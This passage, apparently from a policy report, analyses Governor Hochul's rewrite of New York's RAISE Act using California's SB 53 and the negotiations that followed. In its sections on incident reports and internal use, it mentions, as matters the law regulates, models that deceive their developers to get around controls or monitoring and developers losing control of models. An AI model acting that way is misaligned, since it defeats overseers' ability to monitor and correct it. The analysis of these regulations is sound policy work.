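The rewrite does not look like a simple favor to Tech:NYC either. Lapowsky's sources said it went further than the association had been asking and dropped even the parts of the RAISE Act that the association had preferred. Someone trying to please that donor would presumably have kept them. The sources were anonymous and disliked the rewrite, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. But their account makes their own side's suspicions about Tech:NYC's money less convincing, which is some reason to believe them.

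Devoe's denial addressed donations but not the other theory, that Hochul was afraid of Leading the Future. One person who had read the rewrite told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Lapowsky added that the ad against Bores had come out many months before his primary, which suggested that the group might also have been trying to influence Hochul. Bores told *Rolling Stone*, in remarks that Fox News relayed, that the attack was "a message to the governor" and that its backers wanted her to fear being next.

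Bores may be right about what the super PAC wanted but wrong that it worked. He also had a political interest in the story, since he was running for Congress as the candidate AI billionaires were trying to stop. The ad probably came too late to cause the rewrite, because it started running in the week of 8 December and Hochul sent her text to lawmakers on the 9th. If fear of the group affected her, the more likely cause was its announcement in November that it would target Bores, which came as she was preparing for re-election.

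Her earlier statements point to a less dramatic explanation. Bloomberg Law noted in August that she had blocked previous attempts to restrict AI. The forum post lists her public remarks on the bill. In August she spoke of "seeking a balance", and in September she said that it was hard when states had different rules and that many companies should be adopting such internal controls themselves. She was therefore already concerned about conflicting state laws before the October fundraiser, and two months before Leading the Future named Bores.

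Lobbyists could have helped form that view, since NetChoice had raised the same concern with her in June. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists, arguing that state laws should be uniform, negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Gounardes recalled feeling "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the December talks. The evidence that lobbyists influenced the outcome is therefore stronger than the evidence that donations or fear did, and the lobbyists were making an argument that Hochul had already made in public.

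## The governor's rewrite, provision by provision

On Tuesday 9 December, Hochul's office sent legislators a draft chapter amendment that replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's language. The press reported it two days later. No outlet is known to have published the draft, so the only sources for its contents are the press reports and SB 53.

### Who saw the draft

Two outlets saw the document. Someone shared it with City & State, and Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reports that the outlet's journalists viewed the proposed changes on Thursday 11 December. Three other outlets relied on people who had read it. Lapowsky, in Transformer, had two such sources. Axios and Dayen, in *The American Prospect*, did not say how many they had. Axios took its list of deleted provisions from one person familiar with the talks.

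Some of these sources may be the same people, and the ones Lapowsky quoted disliked the draft. But the outlets that had the document described it much as those without it did. Hochul's spokesperson declined to discuss the details and did not dispute them.

The reports differ slightly on how closely the draft followed SB 53. City & State called it nearly verbatim, Lapowsky wrote of verbatim language with "minimal changes", and Dayen called it substantially similar. Some changes were unavoidable. For example, SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the New York draft must have named a different agency. The passed bill exempted academic research at universities and applied only to models with some connection to New York. MultiState notes that California's law has neither provision, and it is unclear whether Hochul's draft kept them.

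### The two texts compared

The table below separates what reporters said about the rewrite from what can only be inferred from SB 53. The inferences use the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed | Governor's rewrite | Basis for the rewrite's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of a frontier model that had spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Developers of a frontier model with over $500 million in annual revenue | Press reports |
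| Other developers of frontier models | No duties | A basic report on each new model, and incident reports | SB 53 |
| Distilled models | Included if the computing cost over $5 million | No special provision | Press reports |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | SB 53 |
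| Safety document | A detailed protocol with reasonable protections | A framework describing the developer's approach | Press reports |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition | Press reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Press reports and SB 53 |
| Trigger for incident reports | Critical harm, or certain events that show an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have caused harm, plus some deception by a model | SB 53 |
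| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | No regular reports | Summaries to the state every three months | Press reports and SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million per violation | Press reports |
| Whistleblower protections | None | Probably none | Later New York text |

By copying California's enacted SB 53, Hochul was asking New York's legislators to accept several weaker terms that California's had adopted only three months earlier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, California's legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' objections. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced "safety and security protocols",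 the term in the RAISE Act as passed, with "frontier AI frameworks", and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused actual harm.

### Which companies had to comply

The passed bill covered companies based on how much they spent on computing, while SB 53 bases its main duties on their revenue. Under the B print published by the New York State Senate, this spending included only the computing for a model's final training run, priced at average U.S. cloud rates when training began. It excluded salaries, data and earlier experiments.

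A model that wasn't distilled from a larger one had to cost more than $100 million on this measure to qualify as a frontier model. Any company that had trained a non-distilled frontier model therefore automatically passed the $100 million test for developers, so that test mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training that refine the model. The definition has no cost test. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

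A laboratory with no revenue might spend $150 million on the final training run of one model, using more than 10^26 operations. The passed bill would have imposed every duty on it, including the safety protocol, the deployment prohibition and the seventy-two-hour incident report. Under SB 53's terms, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. When it released the model, it would have to publish a short report of basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to write a safety framework or publish any risk assessment. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so the laboratory would not be fined for ignoring the duties it did have.

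The laboratory's duties would also depend on how it had divided its money. If it had spent $75 million on each of two ordinary models, neither would have been a frontier model under the passed bill, and the laboratory would have had no duties under it. SB 53's lighter duties would still apply if training either model had taken more than 10^26 operations.

A company with $2 billion in revenue that had trained the same $150 million model would face the full duties of both texts. If computing became cheap enough for the company to pass 10^26 operations for $80 million, the passed bill would no longer apply, but SB 53's terms would apply in full. If the company only sold products built on other firms' models, neither text would apply, however much it earned.

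The argument for a spending test is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, which its developer's sales don't reliably indicate. City & State pointed out that many AI developers attract millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing. A revenue test also takes effect late, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that launched its first product in January and earned $2 billion by December would not count as large until the following year. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

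A company that can spend $150 million on one training run can presumably afford to write a safety plan, so the usual argument for a revenue test, that it protects young companies, is a weak reason to exempt the laboratory in the example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used that argument in an earlier analysis, writing that its members had added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

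A better argument is that revenue is easier to establish than computing cost. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and the public can look it up if the company's shares are publicly traded. The bill the legislature passed relied on the developer's reasonable estimate of its computing cost, which an outsider would have struggled to verify.

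MultiState concluded that both tests capture the most advanced developers. That is fair for established companies with large sales, but the choice of test matters more for a new laboratory that builds a powerful model before it has customers.

Hochul's test measures revenue, not profit, so it can cover a foreign company that loses money. City & State's December article was too broad in suggesting that the test would exclude less profitable companies, like those in China. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small Chinese laboratory owned by a large technology company would be covered through its parent's sales.

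Lapowsky and Axios both reported that the rewrite dropped the passed bill's provisions on distilled models, which supporters had hoped would apply to DeepSeek. SB 53 does not exempt distilled models, so it would still cover one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But developers use distillation partly because it takes less computing, and many distilled models would fall below that threshold. The passed bill would also have missed many of them, since a company spending $6 million on each distilled model would have had to make seventeen to meet the $100 million test. The provisions were more useful against a company that spent heavily on distillation, such as the laboratory with two $75 million models, if it had distilled both from a frontier model.

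### Safety plans and unsafe releases

Both texts required large developers to publish a safety document and review it every year. The passed bill required the document to describe "reasonable" protections that, if carried out, would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. The attorney general could therefore have argued in court that a company's protections were too weak.

SB 53 requires a framework describing how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the capability levels at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and its security against theft of unreleased models. According to the California committee's September analysis, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Axios's source was therefore right that the rewrite dropped the requirement for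 detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk of harm.

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework and allows a fine if it does not, so the framework is still more than a publicity document. But this rewards companies for being cautious in what they promise. A developer can be fined for skipping a demanding test it committed to, but it could hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate testing."

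New York officials would also have lost the power to demand a nearly unredacted protocol, and companies would no longer have had to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat their tests. SB 53 instead requires a company to explain its redactions, as far as it safely can, and to keep the redacted information for five years.

City & State, Lapowsky, Dayen and Axios all reported that the rewrite dropped the deployment prohibition. Lapowsky added that a company could now release a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. That is true unless the company's framework ruled out such a release, in which case going ahead would violate the law. But the company could rewrite the framework first, and it would have thirty days to publish the new version with its reasons.

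Under the passed bill, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines, which come only after a violation.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison written while the New York bill was pending, lists the deployment prohibition under the heading "strict liability". The label is misleading because strict liability makes a company responsible for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, while the passed bill prohibited only releases that created an unreasonable risk.

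### Incident reports

The change from seventy-two hours to fifteen days is the easiest to see, but the change in what companies had to report was at least as important. Both Lapowsky and City & State wrote that under California's language a company would have to report only harm that had already happened. This is nearly right. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them do require harm:

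- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind of incident requires no injury or damage, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The passed bill had no such exclusion. The California committee accurately wrote that legislators' September change limited "certain categories" of incident to actual harm.

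Suppose criminals copy the weights of a powerful model, but nobody has been hurt yet. The passed bill would have required the developer to tell the state within seventy-two hours if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft is not a critical safety incident until it results in death or injury, which is too late for the state to warn people before anyone is harmed.

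Axios's source said the rewrite had dropped the requirement to report security incidents. That is fair for thefts like this one but wrong for incident reporting in general, and Axios notes in the same article that California's law requires companies to report safety incidents.

SB 53 also has a faster rule for emergencies, which Dayen mentioned but Lapowsky and City & State did not. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within twenty-four hours, a shorter deadline than the one the New York legislature passed. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not cover the stolen weights before someone was hurt, even if the thieves were dangerous.

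The two reporting deadlines also ran from different moments. SB 53's fifteen days begin when the developer discovers the incident. The passed bill's seventy-two hours could begin earlier, once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The bill required evidence that the risk had increased, but it did not mention imminence, so the harm could still be far off. City & State, however, described this as a duty to report when a company believed that harm or a threat was imminent.

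SB 53's reporting rules apply to every frontier developer, including those with no revenue. They cover more companies than the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, but smaller developers face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report.

### Fines

Lapowsky and Dayen both reported that the rewrite capped fines at $1 million. The passed bill had allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For the company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum would fall from 0.5% of annual revenue for a first violation, or 1.5% for later ones, to 0.05%.

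California's cap applies to each violation, so a company that failed to publish a required report and also broke its own framework could pay more than $1 million. But a large developer could treat a single fine as a minor cost of releasing a model on schedule. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws might deter it more than the fine would.

### What the rewrite added

The rewrite did not weaken every part of the bill. Dayen reported that companies would have to send the state their assessments of risk from models every three months. SB 53's provision is narrower than that suggests. It requires large developers to send only summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. They can choose another reasonable schedule if they notify the state in writing. The summaries are confidential.

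The passed bill counted most internal use of a model as deployment, so its safety duties applied to that use, but it did not require regular reports to the state. Such reports would still have been a useful addition, because companies often use a model themselves before they release it, and the model could get around its developer's controls during that period.

SB 53 also requires large developers, when they release a model, to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The passed bill required companies to record and keep their test results, but the public would have seen only the safety protocol. SB 53 requires the summaries only from large developers, while smaller ones publish just the basic facts, although the Future of Privacy Forum says that all frontier developers must publish the summaries.

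The definition of the harms to prevent was broader than the passed bill's in some ways and narrower in others. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, compared with at least a hundred in the passed bill, and includes catastrophes caused by a model evading its developer's or user's control. It also has none of the passed bill's conditions that limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model. But of the crimes a model might commit on its own, SB 53 covers only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, a narrower range than the passed bill covered. It also excludes dangerous information that people could already find elsewhere in a similar form. Neither definition would cover a blackout caused by a hacker using a model as a tool.

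The rules on honesty became somewhat stricter. The passed bill prohibited a company from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements in its safety documents. California's SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, unless the company acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A careless falsehood in a press interview could therefore violate SB 53 but not the passed bill.

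It is less clear whether Hochul's draft included California's whistleblower protections. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The New York sponsors had removed whistleblower protections from their own bill in June, so a complete copy of SB 53 would have restored such protections. Axios mentions them when it describes California's law, but does not say that they were in Hochul's draft, and neither do Lapowsky, Dayen or City & State.

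Hochul probably copied only the part of SB 53 that regulates AI developers' models, leaving out the whistleblower chapter and California's plan for a public computing cluster. The best evidence is indirect. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the later chapter amendment, also used SB 53 as its base and has no section on whistleblowers. If Hochul had offered whistleblower protections in December, the sponsors would have had little reason to refuse them, even though Bores thought them largely redundant.

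## 11 to 19 December: the standoff and the sponsors' counterproposals

When Hochul's rewrite became public on Thursday 11 December, she had nine days left to sign or veto the bill. Reporters learned a good deal about the two sides' opening positions that week and about the result after she signed, but much less about the bargaining in between. No written counterproposal from Gounardes and Bores has surfaced, so their requests must be inferred from the final terms.

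### From stalemate to agreement

At first the governor's office seemed unwilling to bargain. "The message has been very clear: Take it or leave it," one source told Lapowsky. Three people with knowledge of the talks told City & State that legislators had received the rewrite as a final offer and that the two sides had hardly discussed a compromise since. Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of SB 53.

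These accounts cover only the first few days, since Hochul's office sent the rewrite on Tuesday and City & State published its account later that week. Negotiators often present an opening offer as final, and anyone who wanted Hochul to change her position had a reason to tell reporters that the leaders would refuse. The sources may still have described the mood correctly. After the signing, City & State again wrote that the governor had treated her proposal as a best offer and that the two sides had seemed stuck.

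The sponsors would not discuss the rewrite or the state of the talks with City & State. Gounardes would only compare their bill to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini." Fox News reported that he wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of the technology companies and investors behind Trump's plan to block state laws.

In a radio interview broadcast on Sunday 14 December, Bores became the first named participant to confirm that the two sides were discussing terms. He said the bill was "in active negotiation with the governor" and might change, according to the transcript in Connecticut Public's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025). He was answering questions about the executive order that Trump had signed on Thursday evening, so he spoke between then and Sunday, no more than three days after the first reports of a standoff. Either the talks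 had picked up quickly or Bores was making them sound better than they were.

Some of the bill's supporters were less flexible in public than its sponsor. In the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025), dated 15 December, director Sacha Haworth still urged Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. By 16 December, Bores was saying that conversations with the governor's office were continuing, according to the public broadcaster WSKG. Three people familiar with the talks spoke anonymously because the talks were still under way.

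Hochul's public statements don't show when she changed her position. From 11 to 16 December, her spokespeople gave reporters almost the same sentence, that she "remains committed to advancing AI responsibly as she reviews the legislation". The best evidence on timing is a statement from Bores, which Axios quoted on the day of the signing, that his negotiations that week with Hochul and Gounardes had succeeded. On the 16th he had described the talks as unfinished, so the two sides probably settled in the last three or four days before the signing.

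The roles of the Assembly speaker, Heastie, and the Senate majority leader, Stewart-Cousins, are harder to establish. City & State credited "legislative leaders" with strengthening Hochul's proposal. Bores named only the two sponsors and the governor, and MultiState mentions only Bores and Hochul. None of these accounts ties a particular demand or meeting to either leader, but they do report that the leaders refused to pass a copy of SB 53. That refusal mattered because Hochul could not get her amendments without their votes.

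The legislative leaders may simply have backed the sponsors and left the wording to them. That would have been sensible, since Hochul was negotiating changes to many other bills at the same time. According to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025), she was working through more than 100 bills before the new year, and in the week of the RAISE Act signing she also announced a deal on physician-assisted death. No report suggests that the leaders traded one bill against another, though dealing with her on so many at once would have allowed it.

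### How serious the veto threat was

MultiState wrote in January that Hochul had "reportedly threatened" to replace the bill with California's text or veto it. City & State's account, published during the talks, was more cautious. Its sources thought a veto likely if the rewrite was her last offer, because they expected the leaders to reject it, but they did not claim that Hochul had said she would veto the bill. Her spokesperson did not address the possibility of a veto when City & State asked.

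Everyone involved knew that Hochul could veto the bill, and she had little need to say it. In October, people following the bill had told Transformer that they thought an outright veto unlikely. A veto was still unattractive in December, partly because Newsom had already signed a law on the same subject. It would also have come about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, and Hochul had just told reporters how much she wanted to keep the power to make such laws.

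The sponsors had reasons to settle too. If Hochul vetoed the bill, they would have to start again in January, and Bores would enter the last months of a congressional primary without the law he was best known for. But they would have lost little by refusing the rewrite if, as one of Lapowsky's sources believed, it was hardly different from a veto. Both sides could therefore do better with a text between the passed bill and SB 53 than with no deal. That may explain how a standoff that looked hopeless on 11 December ended eight days later, although none of the negotiators has given this account.

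### What the sponsors asked for

Gounardes later acknowledged that he and Bores had wanted a different starting point and did not get it. Bores publicly defended the deployment prohibition until at least 16 December. He compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which learned before anyone else that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them.

Bores described the prohibition more narrowly than the bill did. He told the radio audience that companies could not release models that "fail their own tests", but the passed bill's ban did not depend on a company's own tests. According to WSKG, lobbyists were telling Hochul that the bill's wording was vague. A ban based on a company's own tests would have been an obvious compromise because it would have partly met that complaint, but no source reports that the sponsors offered one. Bores may only have been simplifying for listeners.

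The sponsors' most clearly successful demand was on incident reporting. Hochul's rewrite had allowed companies fifteen days to report an incident, and the agreed changes restored the passed bill's deadline of seventy-two hours. The sponsors also restored the duty to report when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Axios credited them with securing stronger reporting rules, which supports the inference from the texts that the sponsors won these terms.

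The bill that the legislature passed in June already contained the seventy-two-hour reporting deadline, and Hochul's first offer would have removed it. Yet in her approval memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, she listed seventy-two-hour reporting among the "clarifications" that she had agreed with the legislature. That description could wrongly suggest that she had added the deadline.

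The fines also look like the result of a counterproposal, though nobody has described one. The two sides settled on maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the figures in the passed bill. The first-violation maximum matched California's, and the sponsors kept the tripled maximum for later violations. The sponsors may have first proposed a higher figure.

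Other changes suggest that the two sides ended up editing Hochul's text phrase by phrase. City & State reported that companies would have to explain how they "handle" risks, where California's SB 53 has "approach", and that the negotiators had added the word "detail". Such small edits would have been of little use to the sponsors if they still hoped to restore the passed bill's test of reasonable protections. By then, they had presumably accepted SB 53 as the base and were trying to strengthen it.

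It is much less clear who proposed the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, because neither the passed bill nor SB 53 contained one. In their announcement on the New York State Senate website, the sponsors listed it first among the protections that went beyond California's, and Gounardes stressed to City & State that it had broad authority. But Hochul promoted it too, and she had reasons to want it. The department is part of her administration. She also complained in her memorandum, which Berman and Oberfield quote, that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and an office with power to write regulations could supply the missing detail.

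Later interviews have added little about the talks. In May 2026 Bores told the New York Editorial Board, in *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), that the governor's proposed changes "did significantly water down the bill". He said the final version was weaker than the one the legislature had passed, and weaker still than his earlier drafts, but the strongest in the country. He did not explain how the talks had moved from the governor's proposals to the final version. When a journalist asked whether money from the AI industry had frightened Hochul, he said that was a question for her, although in December he had said openly that the super PAC wanted to intimidate her. In May he was still a candidate and had little to gain from quarrelling with a governor of his own party. He had lost the primary by July, when he discussed the politics of AI with two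 *Lawfare* editors (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores*).

### Whether SB 53 was a minimum or a maximum

The disputes over individual terms reflected a disagreement about how closely New York should follow California's existing law. Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, argued for copying it. She said Congress had not acted and companies were already preparing to follow California's framework. Because every major technology company operates in both states, she argued, matching laws would let two Democratic governors set rules that in practice covered the whole country, and companies would have only one set of definitions to learn.

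This argument applies even if New York's additions are good in themselves. If New York improves on California, Illinois may improve on New York in a different way, and each improvement gives companies another document to prepare. Bores accepted part of this argument, agreeing in the radio interview that fifty different state standards with no federal one could, in theory, hold back development.

Bores denied that this was happening. He said California had the only transparency standard and New York had "the only pending real safety standard". The distinction depended largely on the deployment prohibition, since both texts made companies publish plans and report incidents, but only New York's would have stopped a release. Once the sponsors gave up the prohibition, New York's law was much closer to what Bores had called a transparency standard.

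The sponsors' side also worried that if New York copied California's law, other states might go no further. A source told Lapowsky that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling". City & State explained that once two large states shared a text, people would treat it as the national standard, and other states would find it harder to pass anything stronger. Industry could then object to each new proposal as a departure from an agreed rule. Dayen suggested that Hochul's rewrite might make Trump's efforts to block state laws unnecessary, because the states would have limited themselves.

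A company can often satisfy both states by following the stricter rule. A developer that reports an incident within seventy-two hours also meets a fifteen-day deadline, though it has to notify two agencies. A ban on unsafe releases would not conflict with California's law, which does not require anyone to release a model. For rules like these, a stronger New York law would also have produced a national standard, set at a higher level.

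Different definitions cause more trouble, because a company would have had to apply a spending test and one list of harms in New York, and a revenue test and another list in California. Where the two lists overlap, this would have duplicated work with no obvious gain in safety. Samuels's argument is therefore stronger for common definitions than for a common level of strictness. The sponsors could have accepted California's definitions and still asked for tougher duties, and the terms they got on incident reports roughly follow that pattern. But they would have had to give up the spending test, which was meant to cover powerful laboratories with few sales.

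SB 53 did not take effect until 1 January 2026, so in December neither side could know from experience whether fifteen days was too long to wait for an incident report or whether companies would write useful safety frameworks.

### What a copy would have added

Lapowsky called a New York copy of SB 53 "largely redundant". She compared it with the privacy laws that technology companies have promoted in one state after another. Those laws give rights only to a state's own residents, so they don't protect people in other states. SB 53 instead regulates how companies build and document their models. When a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California's law, New Yorkers can read it too and benefit from any precautions the company takes.

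This claim is largely right about what companies would have to do. A close copy would have covered the same developers and required the same documents from them. But, as Lapowsky noted, New York's attorney general could also have enforced it.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and that office may lack the staff or the will to sue a powerful company based in its own state. If a developer published a false statement about its model's risks and California did nothing, New York could still have brought a case. If both states sued, the company might have faced a fine of up to $1 million in each. The extra fine would matter little to a company with billions in revenue, but a second investigation by independent officials could matter more.

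A copy would probably also have let New York officials receive incident reports directly, without waiting for California to share information, and it would have stayed in force if California repealed or weakened its own law. Congress could still have overridden both laws, or a court could have ruled that rules of this kind were unconstitutional.

The claim that signing a copy would differ little from a veto was therefore exaggerated, at least legally. It was easier to defend as a judgment about whether the copy was worth six months of campaigning, since the sponsors would have gained a second enforcer for rules they considered too weak.

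The redundancy argument is also a problem for Samuels. If California's law already governs every major developer, the country has something close to a national standard without New York, and a veto would have kept the rules as uniform as copying California's law would. New York could still add political weight by showing other states and Congress that a second large state had accepted the same text. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made roughly this point after the signing. He told *The New York Times*, in remarks Andrews quotes, that a federal standard would be best but that having both states was "a big step in the right direction".

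### How Trump's executive order entered the talks

Trump signed his executive order on the evening of 11 December, shortly after the first reports of Hochul's rewrite. WSKG wrote that it "complicated the deliberations". An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so WSKG overstated its effect in describing it as pre-empting states' power to regulate AI. The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to Andrews. It also directed officials to develop a national framework, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

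Reporters had asked Hochul about the plan on 8 December, three days before Trump signed the order. "We are an AI supportive state," she said, adding that rules to protect people should come from Washington. She acknowledged that the order was a factor in her decision-making, but WSKG did not report which way it influenced her.

Trump's order gave Hochul some reasons to match California. It was aimed at "onerous and excessive" state laws, as the radio interviewer described it, and the Justice Department would have found it harder to describe a short list of disclosure duties that way than a ban on releasing models. If it sued anyway, New York and California could have defended the same text together. Matching laws would also have weakened Trump's main complaint, that companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". According to Lapowsky, some people had already suggested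 SB 53 as the basis for a national standard.

But copying California would not have protected New York from a lawsuit, since the order was directed at existing state laws as well as new ones. If Hochul expected a lawsuit either way, she might as well have defended the stronger bill. Bores argued that the order changed little, because the Justice Department and the companies had always been free to challenge state AI laws in court and had not done so. The lack of lawsuits was less reassuring for New York, because its bill was not yet law and nobody could have been expected to sue over it. His better argument was that the companies would find it hard to call the bill's duties onerous, because the bill was based largely on promises they had already made.

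The sponsors also had a political argument for standing firm. Hochul's office repeatedly said that New York was leading "in the absence of federal leadership", which was hard to reconcile with weakening a bill in the same week that Trump attacked state AI laws. Gounardes made this point in his post on X.

Hochul sent her rewrite two days before Trump signed the executive order. She knew the order was coming, but its signing cannot explain why she wanted California's text. After he signed it, she moved away from that text and accepted faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations. If she favored SB 53 because she feared a federal lawsuit, that fear did not stop her from making these concessions. The order may even have helped the sponsors by making a veto more embarrassing. On the day she signed the RAISE Act, Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about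 protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she did.

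## 19 December 2025: what each side obtained

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 exactly as the legislature had passed it in June. BillTrack50's bill-tracking page, *NY S06953* (2025), lists her approval memorandum, number 76, as the last step. In return, lawmakers agreed to make the changes she wanted the following year, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025), which cites *The New York Times*.

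That evening, the enacted law therefore still prohibited unsafe releases. It also used computing costs to decide which companies it covered, as the National Law Review pointed out. It was due to take effect in ninety days, on 19 March 2026, but few people expected to have to comply with it. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that he did not think anybody in the state government was treating the March date as real. He called the signed text "an interstitial placeholder" for the agreed one.

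The agreed text did not become public until 6 January, when lawmakers introduced it as a bill. Until then, lawyers and reporters worked from press releases, Hochul's memorandum and their own sources, and some mixed the agreed terms with those of the passed bill. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) correctly gave the new revenue threshold but kept the passed bill's clause on distilled models and its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, though it acknowledged relying on reports. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enabled. In fact, both versions let the attorney general seek penalties from developers only for breaking the law's own rules, not for the events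 themselves.

### The approval memorandum

Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". This is fair for several of the bill's key terms. The bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk. It also required developers to report certain events that increased the risk of critical harm, without specifying how large the increase had to be. Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that one could read this requirement to cover even a very small increase.

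The agreed text is more specific about what a company must write, because SB 53 lists the subjects a safety framework has to cover. But it also has vague terms. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", which Borgia said lets companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. The vague terms in the passed bill could have exposed a developer to a lawsuit, while those in the agreed text mostly let developers use their own judgment. A wish for precision therefore doesn't fully explain why Hochul preferred California's text.

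Hochul recorded the deal in a memorandum, and Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces the passage. Developers would publish frameworks "with standardized criteria" and report critical safety incidents to a new office within seventy-two hours. If someone unconnected with the developer had modified the model, the developer could describe in its report the limits of what it knew.

This allowance is most useful to companies that publish their models for anyone to change. The AI Alliance had argued in June that such companies could not foresee or prevent every misuse. Berman and Oberfield thought the provision would "dampen the sting of liability", but Hochul's wording is narrower. It lets a developer explain what it doesn't know but doesn't excuse anyone from filing a report. No published account identifies who asked for the allowance.

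The same passage omits the revenue threshold, the fines and the end of the deployment prohibition, which were among the deal's most important terms. It also mentions only incidents that a developer has determined to have occurred, not those it reasonably believes have occurred. Hochul's office used the same narrow wording in its press release, according to Axios. The sponsors' release, which the New York State Senate published, included reasonable belief. The bill introduced in January shows that the sponsors described the agreement correctly.

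### Incident reports

On incident reporting, Hochul moved furthest from her rewrite of the bill. She had proposed California's fifteen-day deadline and, according to City & State, requiring reports only once an incident had definitely taken place. The agreement gave developers seventy-two hours from when they either determine that a critical safety incident has occurred or learn enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. This wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the law that later put the agreement into effect.

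Suppose a developer has lost control of one of its models, and at 9 a.m. on a Monday its engineers are investigating whether the model caused several injuries. The deadline depends on what they know at that time. The table's middle column is based on City & State's description of the rewrite and the text of SB 53.

| What the developer knows at 9 a.m. on Monday | Deadline under the governor's rewrite | Deadline under the agreement |
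|---|---|---|
| It has concluded that an incident occurred | Tuesday, fifteen days later | 9 a.m. on Thursday |
| It has reached no conclusion but has enough facts for a reasonable belief | None yet | 9 a.m. on Thursday |
| It has a suspicion and little evidence | None yet | None yet |
| It has discovered an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 9 a.m. on Tuesday, to an authority such as the police | 9 a.m. on Tuesday, to an authority such as the police |

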